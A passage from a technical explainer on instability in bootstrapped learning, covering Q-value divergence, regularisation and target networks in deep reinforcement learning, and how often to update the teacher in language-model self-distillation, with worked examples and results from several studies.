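The amount of bootstrapping made the largest difference. With plain targets, soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs that bootstrapped after one step and 21% of runs that bootstrapped after ten. Favouring experiences with large errors raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks were expected to diverge less because they would behave more like tables, but the rate rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones.

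Many estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues found the same pattern when they added one more learnable parameter to the two-state example. The estimates seemed to diverge but then converged to zero. Training can use the extra parameter to reduce the error in a way that isn't possible in the original example.

Runs with unrealistic estimates usually played worse. Some runs with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the inflation left the ranking of actions mostly unchanged. The best-scoring configuration used plain Q-learning targets, ten measured rewards before bootstrapping, and a large network.

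These results are reassuring about DQN in its usual setting, where the system keeps playing and can discover that an overrated move is bad. Offline reinforcement learning lacks that correction because the system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) later reported unbounded divergence in this setting. In its simulated robot tasks, the estimates grew until the network's parameters were no longer valid numbers.

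Their explanation closely matches the two-state example. Raising the estimate for one action also raises the network's estimate for the next action in the target. If γ times that side effect is larger than the intended change, the gap between the estimate and its target widens with each update. In the two-state example, that product is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for every intended change of 1. The actions that caused the divergence were at the extremes of the possible range, far from the data, where the network's estimates responded most strongly to updates made elsewhere.

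The theory also predicted when training would fail. In one run, Yue and colleagues fitted a straight line to the inverse of the error between steps 450 and 500. Extended forward, the line reached zero at step 605, where the network broke down. Their analysis left out target networks. It also assumed that the preferred actions had stopped changing, a pattern they observed but could not fully explain.

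They then trained several methods on only 1% of the individual steps in their datasets, chosen at random. Estimates diverged under every method, including those designed to stay close to the data or to keep estimates low. Complete episodes help prevent this because the state that supplies one target also receives its own updates, as B does in the two-state example. Keeping only a random 1% of steps removes most of those updates.

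Theory still lags behind practice. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood, and as unstable in general even when the approximation is linear. Some variants are provably stable, including one that combines a target network with a limit on the size of the estimates.

### Whether regularisation solves the problem

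Regularisation adds a penalty to training, usually on the squared size of the weights, and a strong enough penalty can stop the divergence in the two-state example. A penalty of strength η changes the multiplier to 1 + α(2γ − 1 − η). With γ = 0.99, any η above 0.98 makes w shrink to zero, as long as the steps are small. This example is a very favourable test of regularisation because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which happens to be the right answer.

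*The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) gives examples in which regularization fails to make the value estimates accurate. One has three states with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05, and features that can represent those values almost perfectly. For some off-policy data distributions, the TD solution is never more accurate than guessing zero for every state, however strong the regularization penalty. Without a penalty the estimates are far off, and with a very strong one they are all zero.

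A small penalty can also create a new problem. With a single weight, the solution to the updates is w = b/(a + η), where η is the penalty and a and b depend on the data. In ordinary supervised learning, a is never negative, so a larger η always brings w closer to zero. With off-policy bootstrapping, a can be negative, and a larger η can then push w away from zero. If a = −0.05 and b = 0.1, the solution is −2 with no penalty, −10 with η = 0.04 and −100 with η = 0.049. In the three-state example, with 90% of the data from one state, a penalty of about 0.063 can make the error arbitrarily large.

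A developer could avoid this by choosing a penalty well above the range that causes divergence, but Manek and Kolter show cases in which every penalty that strong gives worse estimates than guessing zero. They also give three data distributions for which no single penalty works well on all three. This is a problem because developers usually fix the penalty before training, while the data distribution shifts as the policy changes.

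Manek and Kolter have less evidence for neural networks. They trained 100 networks, each with three hidden units, on a nine-state problem, and found that the error rose at a penalty of about 0.001 before it fell. All of these problems were designed to go wrong, so they show only that regularisation isn't guaranteed to work, and don't show that it usually does harm. Manek and Kolter still consider it a reasonable method if developers test penalties across several orders of magnitude.

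Other experiments suggest that the kind of regularisation matters a lot. In a test by Yue and colleagues, penalising the weights did little to stop divergence, as did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, kept the estimates stable. With 1% of the data, it raised one method's total score on nine tasks from 50 to 300.

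*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) attributes the difference to the way penalties on the whole network push estimates down everywhere, even where the data shows they should be high. Layer normalisation instead limits how strongly an update in one place affects estimates far away, the influence that K measures in Achiam and colleagues' equation. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) combines layer normalisation with a weight penalty and trains successfully without a target network or a large store of past experience. So although Manek and Kolter's counterexamples refute the claim that penalising weights is enough, they don't rule out methods that change how the network generalises.

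### Overestimation from choosing the best estimate

Q-learning has another weakness, unrelated to how a network generalises. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often high partly by luck. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten has an expected value of about 1.54. With two actions it would be about 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.51.

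The target for the previous state then includes that 1.54, multiplied by γ. If the next state's estimates are already too high by b on average, the new target is too high by γ(b + 1.54). If fresh errors of the same size appear in every round, b settles at 1.54γ/(1 − γ), which is about 14 for γ = 0.9 and 152 for γ = 0.99. The discount keeps this total finite, so overestimation doesn't make estimates stored in a table diverge, but it can still push them into the hundreds in a game where every reward is zero.

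As *ADDQ* (2025) points out, the harm comes from uneven errors, since a uniform overestimate leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Suppose an eleventh action has a true value of 1 and the system estimates it exactly. About 82% of the time, at least one of the ten worthless actions will have a higher estimate. Q-learning then chooses the wrong action and passes the inflated estimate back to earlier states.

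Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates. One set picks the action, and the other supplies that action's value for the target. In the ten-action example, the first set still picks the action it overestimates most. The second set's errors are independent of the first's, so its estimate for that action is 0 on average, and the bias of 1.54 disappears. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the method converges under the same standard conditions as Q-learning.

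Double Q-learning can underestimate values. When the actions have different true values, the set of estimates used to pick an action will sometimes pick an inferior one, and an accurate estimate of that action is lower than the best action's value. Double DQN, the version commonly used with deep networks, picks the action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. These are two versions of the same network, so they share many errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the ten-action example would keep 80% of its bias, or about 1.23. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes the Double DQN correction as partial.

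Double Q-learning also has no effect on the two-state example, because each state has only one action. Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues show how much overestimation and divergence overlap in practice. Correcting overestimation without using a target network for the estimates reduced soft divergence from 61% of runs to 33%. Double Q-learning with a target network reduced it to about 10%, but the rate rose from 2% to 23% as training more strongly favoured experiences with large errors.

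## Target networks and learning from a delayed copy

In the two-state example, every update to the estimate also moved its target. A target network is a delayed copy of the network being trained, and using it to supply the estimates in the targets weakens this feedback.

Deep Q-networks used a periodic copy in 2015. With w for the current parameters and θ for the copy's, the procedure is:

1. Copy the current parameters, so that θ = w.
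2. Draw a past experience and compute its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using θ.
3. Adjust w to bring the current estimate closer to that target, leaving θ alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times, then return to step 1.

The other standard form is a moving average. Lillicrap and colleagues proposed it the same year, as Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) recount in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*. After every update to w, the copy moves a small part of the way towards it:

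θ ← (1 − β)θ + βw.

With β = 0.005, the copy needs about 138 updates to make up half of a sudden change in w.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give rounded Atari scores from the original experiments. The experiments tested the target network together with replay, or training on randomly chosen past experiences instead of only the latest ones.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
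|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |

The target network helped in every case, but replay helped much more. When added to replay, the target network raised the score by 32% in Breakout, 21% in Enduro and 82% in River Raid. These are game scores, so they don't measure how often the value estimates diverged.

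### A stable fit inside an unstable loop

While θ stays fixed, the targets are fixed numbers, and matching them is ordinary regression. The two-state example shows how little this guarantees. The estimates are w for A and 2w for B, and the system learns only from the step out of A, with reward 0. If the copy has θ = 10, A's target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. With α = 0.1, w rises from 10 to 10.98, then 11.86, then 12.66, and settles at 19.8. The fit has worked perfectly. The next copy then has θ = 19.8, which makes the new target 39.2. Fitting fully to each copy gives

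w(k+1) = 2γ w(k),

so w still grows whenever γ exceeds 0.5.

The delay slows the growth but doesn't stop it. After 100 updates, w is about 115,000 if the system copies after every update, 1,400 if it copies after every ten, and 19.8 if it copies after every hundred. Even with the last setting, w reaches about 9,300 after 1,000 updates. A moving average also slows the growth. With β = 0.005, w eventually doubles about every 155 updates instead of every 7, but no positive β stops it from growing.

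More data from B would help, but a target network doesn't reduce the amount needed. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the version in which B leads back to itself. Below a critical share of data from B, w grows. At that share, the average update is zero for every w, so training leaves w where it started, with or without the delay.

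A penalty on the size of the weights, known as ridge regularisation, can correct the loop. If each fit also pays λw² for a large weight, the result becomes

w(k+1) = [2γ/(1 + λ)] w(k),

which shrinks when λ exceeds 2γ − 1, the same threshold as without a target network.

### When a complete fit is enough

A delayed copy can, however, prevent divergence in Baird's counterexample, where ordinary updates diverge because the shared weight rises. If the six targets stay at their initial 11.88 for long enough, the inner state's own updates can undo that rise. A complete fit then matches every target exactly, bringing every estimate to 11.88. The next fit brings them to 11.76, and they keep shrinking by 1% per copy.

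Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested the effect of delayed copying in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The estimates diverged without a delay. They still diverged, but more slowly, when the system copied every 5 or 10 updates, and they converged with 500 or more updates between copies.

Their theory follows the error from one copy to the next. It bounds the factor by which the error changes by

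xT + (1 + x)F.

F is the worst-case factor for a complete fit, T is the factor for a single ordinary update, and x measures how much of the fit remains. Each extra update between copies reduces x, so if F is below 1, enough updates bring the expression below 1 even when T is above 1. Suppose a complete fit reduces the error by at least 15% (F = 0.85), while an ordinary update can increase it by half (T = 1.5). The formula then requires 28 updates between copies if each update removes at least a tenth of the remaining fitting gap, and 275 if each removes only a hundredth.

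In the two-state example F is 1.98, so no number of updates is enough.

The result applies to neural networks as well as linear estimates, provided the parameters stay in a region where these conditions hold and the step size doesn't shrink to zero. With very small steps, the current network hardly changes between copies, so the targets are almost the same as without a delay. For this reason, Fellows and colleagues find that periodic copying gives no extra guarantee when step sizes decay. With a constant step size, noise keeps the parameters moving within some distance of the fixed point, and smaller steps reduce that distance.

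Fellows and colleagues also propose a penalty on the distance between the current parameters and the copy. The penalty is zero when the two agree, so it does not move the fixed point. They argue that such regularisation, suitably tuned, can always stabilise the loop, but the two-state example contradicts this as a general claim. With a distance penalty of strength η, a full fit multiplies w by (2γ + η)/(1 + η). This factor is 1.49 for η = 1 and 1.098 for η = 9, and it stays above 1 however large η becomes, so the penalty adds delay without stabilising the loop. Their broader family of penalties also fails here unless the inner fit becomes unstable, which their convergence theorem rules out.

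### What more parameters can guarantee

Che and colleagues prove convergence for linear estimates with more parameters than the data has distinct state–action pairs. Such a model, like the one in Baird's example, can match every target exactly, so the fit no longer undoes the improvement from the backup. The target network must also stay fixed for long enough between copies. Neither condition is sufficient alone. Ordinary updates, for instance, diverge on Baird's example despite the spare parameters.

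Another condition applies to states that supply targets but never receive updates of their own. The model extrapolates their estimates from the ones it has trained. One version of the condition requires that no extrapolated estimate be larger than the largest trained one. The two-state example violates this when the data contains only the step out of A, because B's estimate is always twice A's. Extra parameters wouldn't help if B's features still implied that doubling.

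The condition holds if the data covers every state and action. It also holds for complete episodes, with a suitable correction if a different policy collected the data. For episodes cut short, Che and colleagues add an artificial step from the last state back to itself with reward 0. This ensures convergence but can make the values badly wrong. If the task would have continued with a reward of 1 per step, the last state's true value with γ = 0.99 would be 100, but the system would learn a value of 0.

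Even with full coverage, the error can be up to 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the linear model could achieve, which is 200 times for γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, like the bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

On Baird's example with γ = 0.95, the method's error shrank by about 0.4% per step in the long run, compared with about 0.002% for residual minimisation, which is guaranteed to converge without a target network.

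### Ridge regularisation and its bias

Zhang and colleagues had earlier proved convergence for linear estimates without requiring extra parameters. Their method combines a moving-average target network, a ridge penalty, and two limits on the size of the parameters. The limits can be so large that they almost never take effect, but the proof needs them to keep the target network from moving too fast. The proof also assumes that the policy collecting the data keeps visiting every state and action, that the features are small relative to the penalty, and that the target network learns increasingly slowly relative to the current network.

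A strong enough ridge penalty would make the evaluation of a fixed policy converge without a target network. Q-learning is harder because the action with the highest estimate can change after any update. Q-learning with a target network uses the copy to select that action, which gives the current network a regression problem with a stable solution. The proof covers Q-learning even when the policy that collects the data changes at every step.

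In tests on Baird's example, Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithms converged without a ridge penalty, while the standard algorithms diverged even with a mild penalty. They leave open when the penalty can be zero, but the two-state example shows that it cannot always be zero.

The penalty also changes the value of w that the repeated fits converge to. Suppose the step from A to B now has a reward of −0.98, and B ends the episode with a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99, the true values are 1 and 2, so the correct weight is w = 1. If the system learns only from the step out of A, with λ = 1.5, the fits converge to w = −1.88. Every penalty strong enough to make them converge gives a negative w, which is further from the correct weight than w = 0.

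Manek and Kolter identified this weakness, and a target network doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues do prove an upper limit on the error of penalised solutions, which unpenalised solutions lack. In a different two-state problem, they varied how often each state appeared in the data. Without a penalty, the error became arbitrarily large near one particular mix. With a penalty of 0.01, the error still spiked, but a penalty of 0.02 kept it within bounds.

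Without a penalty, the delay does not change the solution that training leads to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* makes this point for linear estimates learned from on-policy data, where the copied targets lead to the same fixed point as ordinary updates. That fixed point equals the true values only if the model can represent them.

### The cost of waiting

Old targets also delay good information. Suppose a game gives its only reward after 50 moves, and a table of estimates starts at zero. With one-step targets, the reward's effect moves back only one position each time the copy is refreshed, so the opening position's estimate stays at zero until the fiftieth round of fitting. Updates without a delayed copy could pass the information back much sooner, since each target uses the latest estimates.

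*Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) shows that target networks can impair learning, using experiments that refreshed the copy every 4, 64 or 256 updates. Q-learning performed well without a target network on the problems tested, and adding one made it worse. Another algorithm already learned slowly, and longer delays slowed it further.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) propose separating the copy's two roles. They show that a target network acts as a hidden, inflexible regulariser, and they replace it with an explicit penalty on the network's outputs, whose strength a developer can tune directly. This improved performance and reduced the experience needed to learn.

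### Training without a target network

Layer normalisation deals with the problem inside the network. In the two-state example, B's estimate moves twice as far as A's because B's feature is twice as large. If the system rescaled both features to the same length, each update would multiply w by 1 + α(γ − 1), or 0.999, and w would shrink. With only one feature, this would give both states the same value, but a wide network can still distinguish them by the pattern of their features.

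*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* uses this idea to prove convergence without a target network, even with off-policy data. Normalisation limits the length of the features to 1, whatever states the data contains. The final layer can still push training towards instability, but by at most (γ/2)², or about 0.245 for γ = 0.99, if the activation before that layer has a slope of at most 1. A ridge penalty slightly stronger than this cancels the push. The proof requires a sufficiently wide network with smooth activations, bounded parameters and shrinking step sizes. The method has the same bias as other ridge methods.

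In practice the penalty was rarely necessary. On Baird's example, most of the improvement came from normalisation, and the penalty alone made little difference. Normalisation alone was enough in all the other tasks, which included Atari games and cooperative multiplayer games.

The algorithm, called PQN, also replaces the large store of past experience with many copies of the game running at once, so each batch of data comes from the current policy instead of a mixture of old ones. This is closer to on-policy learning, though PQN still sometimes acts at random while its targets are based on the best action. On the full set of 57 Atari games, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN. It needed somewhat more play to do so, but trained about 50 times faster. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 games, and most of its worst results were in games where exploration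 is hard.

Fresh data may not explain PQN's stability. A version that stored a million past experiences reached the same final performance, although training took about six times as long. Removing normalisation hurt performance significantly, as did relying on one-step targets. The best setting gave substantial weight to longer runs of measured rewards. This reduces bootstrapping, the factor that mattered most in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments.

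*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN by redesigning the layers that process the screen, and it also uses no target network. But *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) still describes holding the target fixed as the practical remedy for unstable bootstrapping. PQN's speed also depends on a simulator that can run many games in parallel. A system that learns from a fixed set of medical records can't collect fresh experience, so normalisation is the only remaining argument for training it without a target network.

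## Delayed teachers in language-model self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation trains a language model to match a copy of itself that has extra information. Like a target network, this copy has to be recent enough to be useful but old enough to be stable. Four studies published in 2026 reached different conclusions about how often to update it.

### How a better-informed copy trains the student

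The student first answers a question x without help. The teacher then receives x, the extra information c and the student's answer. It gives a probability for each possible next token at every position in that answer, but doesn't write an answer of its own.

The extra information may be an expert's demonstration, a correct solution, or feedback such as the error message from a program the student wrote. Apart from a cap on how much any one token can contribute, the loss that Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, give for an answer of N tokens is

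L(θ) = (1/N) Σ KL( p_φ(· | x, c, y_<n) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<n) ).

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the student and the teacher, y_<n is the student's output before position n, and the sum runs over all positions. Training on this loss changes only θ. Some versions swap the two distributions or compare each with their average.

Suppose the student gives the right next token a probability of 0.2, and the teacher, which has the solution, gives it 0.9. If there is only one alternative token, the KL divergence is about 1.15, and the update raises the right token's score in proportion to the gap of 0.7. A 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 such corrections, while a reward for a correct final answer provides one number for the whole text.

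The amplifying step is reading the extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured its effect on a tool-use task, in which a model must turn a request into the right software command. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a demonstration. They also read 50 of the model's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests it was not just copying.

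Most of the improvement therefore comes from the demonstration, which is an outside signal. The teacher expresses that information in a style close to the model's own. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly. Direct imitation also caused much more forgetting of other skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues show that one version of the loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

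log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x),

which is positive when the demonstration makes the student's answer more likely. This reward is only as good as the model's understanding of the demonstration. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with direct imitation. At 7 billion parameters self-distillation was four points better, and at 14 billion it was seven points better.

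Training on answers written by the student helped more than training on answers written by the same teacher, probably because the teacher's answers don't contain the mistakes the student makes when it works alone.

But the student can copy habits that only make sense for the teacher. Some of the trained models began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed these phrases, though Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix.

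### Four ways to update the teacher

The loss doesn't determine where the teacher's parameters come from. The main options, the last two familiar from target networks, are:

- **Current student:** φ = θ at every step.
- **Frozen copy:** φ keeps the values the model had before training.
- **Moving average:** φ moves a fraction β of the way towards θ after every step, as it also does in iterated amplification.
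- **Periodic refresh:** the teacher copies the student at fixed intervals.

When the teacher is the current student given the solution as extra information, the loss is zero whenever the solution doesn't change the model's predictions. This can happen either because the student has learned everything it can from the solution or because it repeats one word whatever it reads. A frozen teacher would give a model that repeats one word a high loss, because the original model's predictions would still depend on the solution.

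A moving teacher can make a student more and more confident. Suppose the student is equally likely to write "therefore" or "wait" next, and seeing the solution triples the odds of "therefore". With a frozen teacher, the student's probability of "therefore" rises from 50% to 75% and stops. If the teacher is refreshed whenever the student catches up, the probability continues to 90%, then 96%, then 99%, even though the solution contains nothing new.

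With a moving average at β = 0.05, the odds would triple about every 20 steps once the student follows the teacher closely. As in the two-state example, averaging slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In a real model, the growth could level off, because the solution might have less effect as the student becomes more confident.

### A moving average that helped and one that hurt

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three of these teachers in January 2026. With the current student as the teacher, small random changes in token probabilities fed into the next targets and grew until training diverged. A frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results because it did not reflect what the student had learned. The moving-average teacher followed the student's progress while smoothing out the random changes, and gave the best final performance.

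Two months later, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, reported that a moving-average teacher did worse than a frozen one on competition maths. They first looked at how extra information changes the way a model reasons. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, 100 fairly hard problems with different amounts of extra information, and counted how often it used ten words that usually express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps".

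| What the model saw | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A teacher model that has the solution has little need to express doubt. Training pushes the student to write as if it had the solution too, although it doesn't and may need to detect that an approach is failing and try another.

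With a frozen teacher that saw full solutions, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, fell by about 40%. When the teacher was instead updated as a moving average of the student's parameters (β = 0.05), the student's answers shortened more sharply and its accuracy fell further. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which a confident teacher trains a more confident student, whose parameters then make the teacher more confident still.

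The frozen teacher was therefore the better of two bad options. Cutting the learning rate tenfold delayed the decline but led to the same behaviour. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty raised its count of uncertainty words from 8.8 to only 31.4, and accuracy still fell substantially.

Some evidence suggests that losing these expressions causes part of the damage. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning but penalised the ten words, its answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than under self-distillation. Self-distillation also changed more than the wording. It reduced the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities from 0.378 to 0.248, which means the student's predictions became more certain while more of its answers were wrong.

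### When to refresh the teacher

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, June 2026) tested a wider range of schedules. Qwen3-8B was trained on multiple-choice chemistry questions, with four attempts at each question. The teacher usually saw another of the model's own attempts, selected from those that matched the answer key.

The scores below are the share of correct answers on 210 test questions, with 16 samples per question.

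| Teacher schedule | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh every step | Stopped at step 16 | – |
| Refresh every 2 steps | 0.225 | – |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 0.669 | – |
| Refresh every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.000 |
| Moving average, β = 0.04 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Frozen from the start | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Refresh every 50 steps, then frozen from step 100 | – | 0.765 |
| Refresh only after evidence of progress | – | 0.806 |

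When the teacher changed at every step, the model's output length passed 8,000 tokens by step 10 and reached 16,908 by step 14. Refreshing the teacher every 50 steps gave the best score at step 100. In the longer run with the same schedule, the score reached 0.744 at step 187, fell to zero at step 189 and never recovered. The model had started to produce repetitive text.

Guo and colleagues trace this collapse to the refresh at step 150, when the student's predictions were unusually uncertain. That refresh copied the student's temporary state into the teacher in full, and later refreshes copied a model that had already failed. The run that stopped refreshing at step 100 ended at 0.765 without collapsing, which supports part of this account but doesn't show that the student's uncertainty at step 150 was the cause.

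Refreshing the teacher every 50 steps made scores collapse to zero in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 170. Scores did not collapse in the one physics run or the one tool-use run.

The moving average avoided collapse, but it fell from a peak of 0.798 to 0.713. Its entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0, roughly equivalent to going from 2 equally likely tokens to 20. Kim and colleagues observed the opposite, so growing confidence can't be the general explanation for why moving averages fail.

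Guo and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from keeping the teacher completely fixed for long periods, rather than from its age. They chose β = 0.04 for the moving average because it gives the teacher about the same average age as refreshing every 50 steps. But two teachers of the same average age can change at different rates. In the "therefore" example, if the student catches up quickly, the refreshed teacher triples the odds every 50 steps, while the moving average triples them every 25. So the comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of keeping the teacher fixed from the benefit of changing it more slowly.

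Their own method refreshes the teacher only when three conditions hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The average reward over the last five steps is at least 0.05 higher than it was at the last refresh.
3. The longest recent answers are not too long compared with the average, since a growing gap can be an early sign of runaway length.

The second condition uses an outside signal, because the reward depends on the answer key. It also becomes harder to meet with each refresh. In the chemistry run, the teacher changed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The next refresh required a reward of 0.894, which the student never reached, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. The method mostly served to choose a good moment to freeze the teacher.

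Without the reward condition, the score fell to zero at step 218. Without the minimum wait, the teacher changed 12 times instead of 3, and the final score was 0.731. All these versions had peaked at 0.768 or higher, so a developer who looked only at the best score would have missed the difference.

### Restarting and freezing

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) has a better test of whether freezing the teacher between updates helps. It compares a teacher updated by a moving average, which moves 5% of the way to the student at every step, with one that stays frozen for ten steps and then moves 40% of the way at once. The moving average also replaces about 40% of the teacher over ten steps, because 1 − 0.95^10 is about 0.40, so the two methods differ in the timing of the updates but move the teacher by a similar amount.

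Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained on maths for 50 steps. The average in this table covers two maths tests and one test each of science, logic and general knowledge.

| Teacher | AIME (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.71 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | 56.42 | 71.88 |
| Full refresh every 10 steps | 57.50 | 72.94 |
| Moving average, 5% per step | 34.38 | 65.34 |
| 40% refresh every 10 steps | 55.00 | 71.84 |

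Updating the teacher occasionally instead of continuously raised the average by 6.5 points. Almost two thirds of that gain came from AIME. Wang and colleagues argue that a teacher that changes at every step passes its random fluctuations to the student through every token, while a teacher held fixed between updates gives the student a consistent target.

A full refresh beat a frozen teacher by much less, about one point. The AIME test had 60 problems from two years of the competition, with eight answers to each, so the difference there is about 5 answers out of 480.

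Slower moving averages were also much less harmful. On a slightly different set of tests, rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% all gave average scores within half a point of the frozen teacher's after maths training. The frozen teacher scored highest after training on tool use, and the 2% average scored highest after training on science. The 5% average was clearly bad for maths but did reasonably well on tool use.

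The 5% average did much worse when training covered several subjects in turn. Its mean score across ten tests was 60.6% after maths and 55.3% after science, but fell to 0.05% after tool use. The model endlessly repeated the formatting command that puts a box around a final answer. The maths and science prompts had asked for this command, but the tool-use prompts required a different format.

The same feedback can amplify any frequent token. The student generates the command, a teacher recently updated toward the student gives it a high probability, and the next update makes it more common. As this happened, the measured difference between student and teacher dropped sharply, so training would have seemed to be going well judging by the loss alone.

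Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average after the third subject to 23.5%, but tool-use accuracy was still zero. A frozen teacher prevented total collapse but not forgetting. After all four subjects, the last of which was coding, its student solved 10% of the tool-use problems, down from 49% before any training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one reward for each whole answer, improved the average at every stage.

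### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Main task | What the teacher sees | Length of training | Best teacher tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | New skills and facts | A demonstration, with source text for new facts | Usually 2 to 4 passes through the data | Moving average |
| Kim and colleagues | Varied competition maths | A correct solution, with or without its reasoning | About 100 steps | Frozen |
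| Guo and colleagues | Multiple-choice science and tool use | A correct attempt or feedback | 100 or 300 steps | Refresh after evidence of progress |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths, and several subjects in turn | A correct solution | 50 steps for most subjects | Full refresh every 10 steps, for maths |

The variety of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement, since a model can stop hesitating with less harm when the questions are familiar. Kim and colleagues point out that a chemistry dataset from the same source as the one Guo and colleagues used has only six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing. Their own maths dataset has about 14,000 different problems, and they tested the model on competitions outside it.

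They tested this by varying the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to limit the training score. On unseen competition problems, the models trained on the fewest problems lost the most accuracy. Narrow tests can therefore overstate a confident student's ability.

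The amount of information given to the teacher also matters. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solutions, the teacher kept most of its hesitation and the student lost less accuracy. But Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by giving the teacher more information. In their test on facts about recent disasters, the student reached 89% accuracy when its teacher saw both an article and the answer, compared with 75% when the teacher saw only the article. The extra information helps in this case because the student has to learn the facts themselves, whereas solving new problems requires a method that works without that information.

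The frozen-teacher results on maths still seem to conflict, since AIME accuracy fell sharply for Kim and colleagues but rose from 33% to 56% for Wang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues left the model's reasoning section out of the loss in their main experiments. When they included it, AIME accuracy was only 38% with the frozen teacher and 8% with the 5% average. The models and answer-length limits also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

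The length of training matters relative to how fast the teacher changes. If the teacher moves 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the original parameters still make up about 8% of the teacher after 50 steps, but only 0.6% after 100. A short run may therefore end while the original model still has some influence. Wang and colleagues' refreshed teacher ran for only 50 steps on maths, well before the earliest collapse that Guo and colleagues saw with periodic refreshes, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen after 300 steps.

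These results are hard to generalise because they come from few models, all with at most 14 billion parameters and most from the Qwen family or derived from it. Three of the four studies also used variants of the same training method. Robert and Qader warn that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect researchers have not seen in Llama or OLMo models. Wang and colleagues did repeat one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where the frozen teacher scored 51% on AIME and the 5% average scored 42%.

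Small tests add more uncertainty. One AIME competition has 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three points, and Robert and Qader report that repeated samples from the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise but doesn't make the questions more varied. In biology, Guo and colleagues' method scored 0.482 against the moving average's 0.471 over three runs, on a test of 50 questions.

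The collapses are too large and consistent to be noise, and both studies that used the current student as the teacher found it unstable. The ranking of the better schedules is much less certain. In Wang and colleagues' maths experiment, refreshing the teacher every ten steps scored about a point higher than keeping it frozen, but in Guo and colleagues' chemistry experiment it scored about three points lower.

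## Expert iteration and the role of an outside score

In self-distillation, the teacher is better than the student because it has extra information. In expert iteration, the teacher has the same information but more time to search through possible moves. Each finished game also provides a result that doesn't depend on the network's estimates.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the winner on a scale from −1 to 1. The parts of the loop run in parallel, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

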